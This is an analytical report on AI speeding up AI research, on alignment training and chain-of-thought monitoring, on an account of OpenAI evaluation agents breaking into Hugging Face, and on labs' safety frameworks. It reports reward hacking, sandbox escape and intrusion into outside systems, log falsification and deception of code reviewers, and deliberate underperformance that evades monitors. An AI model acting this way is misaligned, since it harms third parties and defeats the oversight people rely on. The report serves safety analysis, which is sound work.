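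In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put the share of AI research and development that Claude led at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. Even if the ratings are right, the share doesn't measure how fast the work was done. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and take as long over it as people used to. The share would also rise if staff gave Claude many extra projects that mattered little.

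Staff surveys measure productivity more directly, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported a 50% productivity boost, and Anthropic (2025) found that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. By March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that their output was about four times what it would have been without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) concluded that a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

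### How well models do research tasks

Tests of particular research skills show large gains, but mostly where the goal is already set. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These numbers depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result does not imply a similar speed-up in training a frontier model. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows very fast improvement.

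Choosing what to do next is harder for AI models. Anthropic's researchers took 129 moments from real sessions in which a colleague had pursued an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, where the human's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So models are getting better at correcting people's poor choices, though as of April they were still well short of good researchers at their best.

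OpenAI's records similarly show that its agents succeeded more often on tasks of most lengths from January to July, but that a human had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Even so, OpenAI believes it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under direction. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

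### The bottleneck

Very large gains in coding can produce modest gains in research. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. A job that used to take ten hours, five of them coding, now takes five and a half. The whole job goes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. In general, if a fraction p of the time goes on work that becomes s times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

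Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speed-up for different values.

| Share of research time that AI speeds up | That work 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once AI has made coding ten times faster, extending AI to other parts of the job achieves far more than making coding even faster.

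The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. But when code takes less time to write, they will probably write more of it, for example by trying six approaches instead of arguing about which one looks best. Kwa uses Anthropic's code figures to estimate how much the extra code helps. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code, because the other work would then take up all their time. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much. So either the proportions aren't fixed or a lot of the extra code is nearly useless.

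Kwa uses a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output is multiplied by M^β, where M is the factor by which the amount of code increases and β is the share of time researchers used to spend coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, each researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done, even if AI helps only with code. The result stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 under quite different assumptions about how easily extra code can replace other work. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code, and to around 2 if the AI's code is also nearly twice as long as it should be. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

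Researchers also need chips to run their experiments. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research and development rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, 2.8 times as much labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. (That this matches the simple example above is a coincidence.)

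With the newer 45-fold figure, the same formulas imply that research would be about 2.8 times as fast, but this estimate is much less reliable. Kwa's answer barely depends on how easily code can replace other work only because 8 is close to e², about 7.4, where the effects of that assumption nearly cancel. The effects don't cancel at 45, so the result depends more on the assumption.

### Measuring progress itself

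The best evidence on progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, who held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the results. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

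METR relied partly on an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when all developers' models are included. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

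METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone has made Anthropic's progress something like 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, which is close to Kwa's estimate, though both involve a lot of guesswork. Readers can't check METR's reasoning very far because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was similar to METR's, at just below two.

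A public measure gives roughly the same result. METR tracks the length, in human working time, of software tasks that models complete half the time. Anthropic reports that this length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, which is 1.75 times as fast. METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models, so the measure may soon stop working.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well the pretrained model predicts text. OpenAI has also released such figures, so outsiders can follow each company's trend. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful as researchers.

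### What still holds the loop back

Computing power is the hardest limit to overcome. Pachocki writes that more computing power drives progress, and that new algorithms mostly come from those who have plenty of it. If he is right, a million AI researchers with no extra chips would spend most of their time waiting for computing time. More chips or more efficient training would ease this limit. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule would make research about 1.6 times faster each year with no help from AI.

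Experiments also take time, since a training run may last weeks even if an agent writes its code in minutes. Developers can save some of that time by testing ideas on small models, provided the results predict what will happen on large ones. Kaplan says researchers already use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Better forecasts of the results of reinforcement learning would presumably save more time.

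Another limit is judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. More capable models might remove this limit too. Anthropic argues that AI could suddenly acquire research taste, as it has other skills, and that most progress comes from patient trial and error anyway. This is plausible, but current training may not produce such judgement. Pachocki says that today's algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify, and judgement is very hard to quantify. METR's doubling likewise applies to well-specified tasks.

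Amodei claims that AI has driven a drastic acceleration since the summer. METR's findings also show an acceleration and tentatively support AI as a cause. They are less clear about its size and start date, because the faster growth in METR's data begins in October 2025 and METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed at first. An average over the following year could also hide a sharper acceleration in the summer.

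Little of the extra output has turned into progress, which is the strongest evidence that the loop will be slower than he fears. Code per engineer rose eightfold and then perhaps 45-fold, while progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, and the figure for all developers is lower. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its figures on agents and experiments.

This evidence weakens Pachocki's position less, because his forecast only requires progress to continue at its current speed. It would still hold if a bottleneck kept the speed-up at a factor of two. On the published evidence, AI systems do speed up the building of their successors, and have roughly doubled the pace of progress at one company. Nobody has shown that progress will keep accelerating, which would probably require both much better judgement and many more chips.

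### Less time between models

Even a doubling matters if safeguards have to be ready before each model, because it leaves people less time to build them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing safeguards for a new model always takes eight months, that the first model arrives after 12 months, and that each model cuts the wait for the next by a quarter. The waits are then 12, 9, 6.75 and about 5 months, so the safeguards are ready in time for the first two models but late for the third. Releasing models at the old rate wouldn't help if each one were a bigger advance, since the safety team would have more to prepare for.

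AI could also speed up safety research, and if it did so by the same factor, the team would keep up. But AI can't speed up some safety work, such as watching how a model behaves over months of real use.

Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its own pace until after it had happened, because the data it uses to judge that pace arrive with a delay, Europa Press reports. In the same filing, Anthropic wrote that, based on what it expects of future models, it could "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

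The loop also strains human oversight. Anthropic reports that as Claude writes more code, human review of that code has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change, and the company estimates it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. A company in a hurry could go further and let AI systems approve each other's work, which would remove the bottleneck but also a safeguard. Anthropic worries that the occasional misalignment in today's models could then compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control.

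Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because alignment is so uncertain. Anthropic similarly told investors that it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. If Anthropic maintains that oversight, human review will remain one of the slowest parts of its development process, and a competitor that checks less could move faster.

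## How alignment training and monitoring work, and where they fail

Developers want models that need less human review, which means relying more on alignment training and monitoring. Neither prevented the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the behaviors that led to it, and the company's best monitors weren't running on the agents involved.

### Goal alignment and value alignment

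Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether an AI system tries to accomplish the goal people set for it, which includes working out what they meant. Value alignment is the ability to hold high-level principles and act reasonably on them when instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is unfamiliar or hostile.

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud-computing bill by a third. A goal-aligned agent tries to cut the bill rather than edit the spreadsheet that reports it. But if the only saving left is to delete another team's backups, and nobody has mentioned backups, the agent needs something more like values to leave them alone. The boundary between goal alignment and value alignment is blurry, since the company presumably wanted to keep its backups and an agent that fully understood the goal would know that. Pachocki accepts this, but he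 means value alignment when he talks about the long-term importance of the problem.

The main difficulty is generalisation, which means applying what a model learned in training to situations that training didn't include. More capable models work with more abstract ideas and in settings less like their training, including settings full of other AI systems. They also need to behave well whether or not they believe people are supervising them. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. So developers have to train a model and then run experiments to find out what it learned.

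### Training against a written document

One of the two main methods builds alignment into reinforcement learning. The developer writes a document, called a specification or constitution, that describes how the model should behave. A grader, usually another AI system, then rewards the model's actions according to how well they follow it. Pachocki says this can work very well in the average case, and it is a core part of how developers make modern assistants.

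Alignment training can fail when a new situation is too unlike the ones in training, or when the grader misses bad behaviour during training. Tasks that nobody can do make the second problem much worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns 1 point for passing a task and loses 1 point if the grader catches it cheating, and that cheating always passes unless the grader catches it. If the grader catches 30% of cheating, a cheating agent earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. An honest agent that passes 60% of the time earns 0.6, so training discourages cheating. But on an impossible task, an honest agent earns 0 while a cheating agent still averages 0.4, so training encourages cheating.

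More generally, if the grader catches a fraction q of cheating and the penalty is c, cheating pays when

1 − q(1 + c) > h

where h is the average reward for behaving honestly. A developer can improve the grader, raise the penalty or raise h, for example by awarding half a point to an agent that correctly reports that a task is broken. With the numbers above, half a point would be enough to make honesty pay.

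### Drawing on patterns from pretraining

The other main method uses what a model has already learned from text. Pretraining data contain many descriptions of honest and considerate behaviour, and many of the opposite. Developers can add writing that shows how a well-behaved AI system acts, or train the model to stay close to the "aligned" part of what it has read. In principle, developers then have less need to cover every situation in training, because the model can apply what it has learned about good conduct in general.

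According to Pachocki, a model that thinks generally aligned thoughts may not stay that way after later training. If developers train it hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, where it still writes things that sound aligned but bends them as needed to reach the goal. For instance, an agent might accept that it shouldn't attack real companies and then conclude, on poor evidence, that the company in front of it is simulated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its September model, mentions earlier security incidents in which other developers' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted outside their task.

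OpenAI invests in both alignment training and monitoring, and each can partly make up for the other's weaknesses. But both are most likely to fail on very hard tasks in unfamiliar settings, which is where developers most want to use their next models.

### High scores and real help

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in Toronto in November 2026 of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading, which researchers call reward hacking.

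The best evidence for the second part of that worry comes from OpenAI's training runs. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the test set-up, obtained the original and copied it into its answer. It received a high reward, so training reinforced this behavior. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and training rewarded that too.

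OpenAI reviewed the records and found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems became more common during a training run for the model that later led the attack on Hugging Face. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate training in which agents work together using an official tool.

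OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It also points out that people sometimes want an agent to find a clever shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise. This is fair, but nobody wanted the shortcuts that the two agents above found. Their cases show that an agent in a leading developer's training can score highly without really helping. They provide much less evidence about whether the result will be a takeover.

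### Reading the chain of thought

Pachocki thinks the ability to check alignment is arguably even more important now than the training methods. OpenAI has bet mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another AI system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage.

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on developers not rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself during training. Suppose a model writes "I can't solve this, so I'll copy the answer" and then copies it. If the developer penalised that sentence, the model could avoid the penalty by no longer copying, or by copying without writing the sentence. The developer couldn't tell which it had learned by reading the reasoning alone. If training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to leave the sentence out. OpenAI has hidden the raw chain of thought from users since its first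 reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid pressure to train it to look presentable.

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less than before on monitoring models' written reasoning. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so it is less clear which parts remain unsupervised. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And better pretraining lets them do more without writing any reasoning.

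OpenAI's measurements of GPT-6 Astra support the last two. To test models' control over their reasoning, OpenAI gave them ordinary questions with odd instructions about how to write the reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. When the reasoning ran 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one case, OpenAI told the models to think about anything except a history question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still answered the question correctly.

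The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning. It estimated that Sol could solve half of the problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra half of those that take 30.9 minutes. The institute notes that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

These abilities make some kinds of deception much harder to catch. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that this was deliberate. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried this covertly, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably. This matters because developers use such tests to decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be.

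In most of these experiments, testers told the model to evade the monitor, so the results show what it can do more than what it tends to do. In one test, however, OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor was reading, and Astra wrote much less reasoning, with none in some of its successful attacks.

Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better, catching every attack in that test. When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve long mathematics problems while writing software, a monitor with the full record always noticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The greatest danger is therefore misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning and looks harmless from outside, such as deliberately poor work. As models learn to do more without writing anything down, they become capable of more misbehaviour of this kind.

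OpenAI doesn't know why Astra has so much more control over its reasoning. That control grew during reinforcement learning, although the company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. If the company is right, leaving the reasoning unsupervised is not enough to keep it trustworthy. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but has not said what that limit is.

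### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could help because it doesn't depend on what a model writes. As a network computes, its units produce numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to particular ideas or steps, and a monitor could in theory watch for a pattern linked to deception.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku for their 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model a difficult calculation and a suggested answer. Its written working looked honest, but the traces showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion. A monitor that read only the written working would have missed this. However, tracing gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

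In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, also from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging, but the success may not be due to interpretability alone, because those three teams could also search the training data. And when a search finds nothing, the model may still have a hidden aim that the tools missed.

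Pachocki compares this work to neuroscience, which can explain various small mechanisms without fully explaining the whole brain. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations, possibly together with the chain of thought. When it released Astra, its monitors still relied on written reasoning and actions.

### What the agents did to Hugging Face

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and METR each published an account of the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone in sandboxes, which are isolated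 virtual computers, without internet access.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other came from this group. OpenAI had also given some agents enough computing time to keep trying for days.

On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

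Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, because the scorer in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check whether they had used the intended flaw. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected that check, so the agents spent the next few days trying to get around it.

The agents were surprisingly organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the group information. But they also quarrelled, overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait.

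One of the agents' efforts targeted Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. By the next day they were inside the company's internal systems, and about 700 agents eventually took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster before an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover them. The next day OpenAI connected them to the intrusion that Hugging Face had already made public.

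The two accounts differ slightly on the agents' motive. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, whereas METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. METR's explanation better fits the fact that the agents already had the flags. But its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's own account.

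### Which boundaries held

Pachocki says the agents kept to one boundary, which was that they would not use social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). When an agent suggested sending a polite email to a dataset's owner and asked the others to consent or veto, the answer was no. Some agents also declined to join the attack. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical", and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

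Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group. One agent paused on the grounds that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, but when another agent posted "GO", it treated this as authorisation and carried on.

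The agents refused to email a person as part of social engineering, but they did not consistently refuse to deceive people. METR describes an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocuous description that would have given any reviewer a false account of the change.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. METR found altered entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two are talking about different records. A method for fooling a scorer could presumably also fool a human investigator who relies on the same record.

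### Missed warnings

OpenAI already monitored chains of thought in many of its training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning, and much of it was incriminating. This is strong evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring can catch real misbehaviour, but it is less reassuring about Astra, which has much more control over what it writes.

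Better detection might not have been enough, because people had already seen some of the signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym evaluation, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents overloaded the software service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the first message board. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July, before the leaders of the response understood that the agents had been communicating. The new message board appeared on 8 July.

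The missing product safeguards mattered too. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. This suggests that fairly ordinary measures can greatly reduce this behavior, provided developers also apply them during testing.

### What OpenAI changed

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also locked away the weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When it published its account a month later, some work was resuming under new controls, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

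The company tightened its sandboxes and restricted their network access. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule directly addresses what went wrong in June, but it helps only if the monitors raise an alert, and outside testers have since found gaps in their coverage.

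OpenAI is expanding its use of training graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This raises both q and h in the earlier formula. OpenAI is also training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks.

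According to METR, as cited by The Decoder, Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Pachocki thinks some recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model were probably motivated reasoning.

### Whether Astra is better aligned

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it has a good deal of evidence for this. The company attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The table shows some of the test results. OpenAI ran most of these tests without its products' safeguards and made several deliberately difficult, so the rates in the table are much higher than in normal use.

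| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard ExploitGym tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
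| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The test with the off-limits system is modelled on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the result is some evidence that this training generalised. The coding simulation is more realistic and shows a smaller improvement. In one of the remaining failures, Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking the user.

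The UK's AI Security Institute found worse behaviour in a different test, which placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. In some runs it invented fake identities to deceive software developers and get malicious code accepted. So the boundary that Pachocki says held in July did not reliably hold for Astra, at least in simulation.

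The institute's environment was a simulation, and Astra often wrote that it might not be real. It is unclear how much this suspicion affected its behavior. Suspicion of being tested may also have affected Astra's good results. In the coding simulation, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI found a similar improvement after excluding cases where either model showed such awareness. This is some reassurance, but the check would miss cases where a model suspected a test without writing that down.

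Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw signs of this awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long Astra was allowed to reason. It also found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But given this awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

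OpenAI argues that better alignment justified releasing Astra even though it is harder to monitor. This is partly reasonable, because a model that rarely tries to misbehave gives a monitor less to catch. But some of the evidence for better alignment itself depends on monitoring. In the coding simulation, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, so a model that revealed less in its reasoning could also have received fewer flags. The office tests are less affected by this problem because they count outcomes, such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. They are probably better evidence that Astra has improved, though they cover much less serious behaviour than an attack on another company.

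## Thresholds, risk reports and outside review

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 because it judged that better alignment made up for weaker monitoring. Leading developers make such decisions under safety frameworks, published rules that link levels of capability to required safeguards. A framework could in principle let a developer show that its safeguards are ahead of its models' capabilities, but the companies have mostly judged their own compliance and have rewritten the rules several times.

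### From a threshold to a decision

A developer begins by choosing a capability threshold, the level at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. For example, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The rating also applies if the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

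The developer then tests each new model against the threshold. Safeguards take time to build, so the tests should give some warning before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally included a "6x scaling buffer" so that the company could scale a model up about sixfold between the warning and the threshold. By October 2024, according to the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026), the company had found that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, and had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead.

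If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add the matching safeguards, such as stricter monitoring, limits on who can use the model, or protection against theft of its weights. Those safeguards also have to work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's document of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automatic filter against chemical and biological misuse.

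Finally, the company decides whether to proceed or hold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. These must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards meet this standard. OpenAI also doesn't specify how small the remaining risk must be, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that the company had broken the rule.

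### What the companies promise about stopping

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with a substantially different one, described in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

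Anthropic now publishes its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and its assessment of the dangers in Risk Reports. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. But every company is free to pause, so this is much weaker than the old promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own procedures. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, so Anthropic's promises now seem to depend partly on what other companies do.

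The roadmap gives outsiders goals to check, but Anthropic can meet them without showing that any particular model is safe. By April it had met two of them by launching a set of "moonshot" research projects and finishing an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. Earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

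Until April 2025, OpenAI promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). It can now release a model with "High" capability once it judges that the safeguards are sufficient. The new rules also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, and they no longer cover persuasion. The current rule that comes closest to an obligation to stop requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

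In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Google DeepMind also extended the framework to misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Before publicly launching a model that reaches a relevant threshold, the company reviews a detailed argument that the risk has been reduced to a manageable level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also does this before large-scale internal use. This is stricter than checking only at release, but the review still comes after training.

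### How OpenAI handled a Critical model

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. It treated the uncertainty about Astra as reason enough to act, which seems right, since waiting for proof would have left a possibly dangerous model with weaker protection.

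The framework required sufficient safeguards during development, so OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI then published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, reporting that the pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in had lasted two weeks. Forlini (2026) also reported this for Fortune in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

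Further tests removed most of the doubt about Astra's abilities. In one, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that took over the underlying computer when the browser opened a file. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

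OpenAI made a considerable sacrifice by holding back work that mattered to it, but the framework was probably only part of the reason. The two-week pause began before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about Astra.

The framework also hadn't prevented the break-in. Its main rule for models rated High concerns deployment, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to Pachocki, monitoring wasn't running because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any framework that requires safeguards only after a model reaches a threshold can fail in this way.

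OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards under research, internal use and public release.

Outsiders also can't easily judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals. OpenAI has other filters behind those refusals and limits access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. However, the framework contains no figure to compare these results with.

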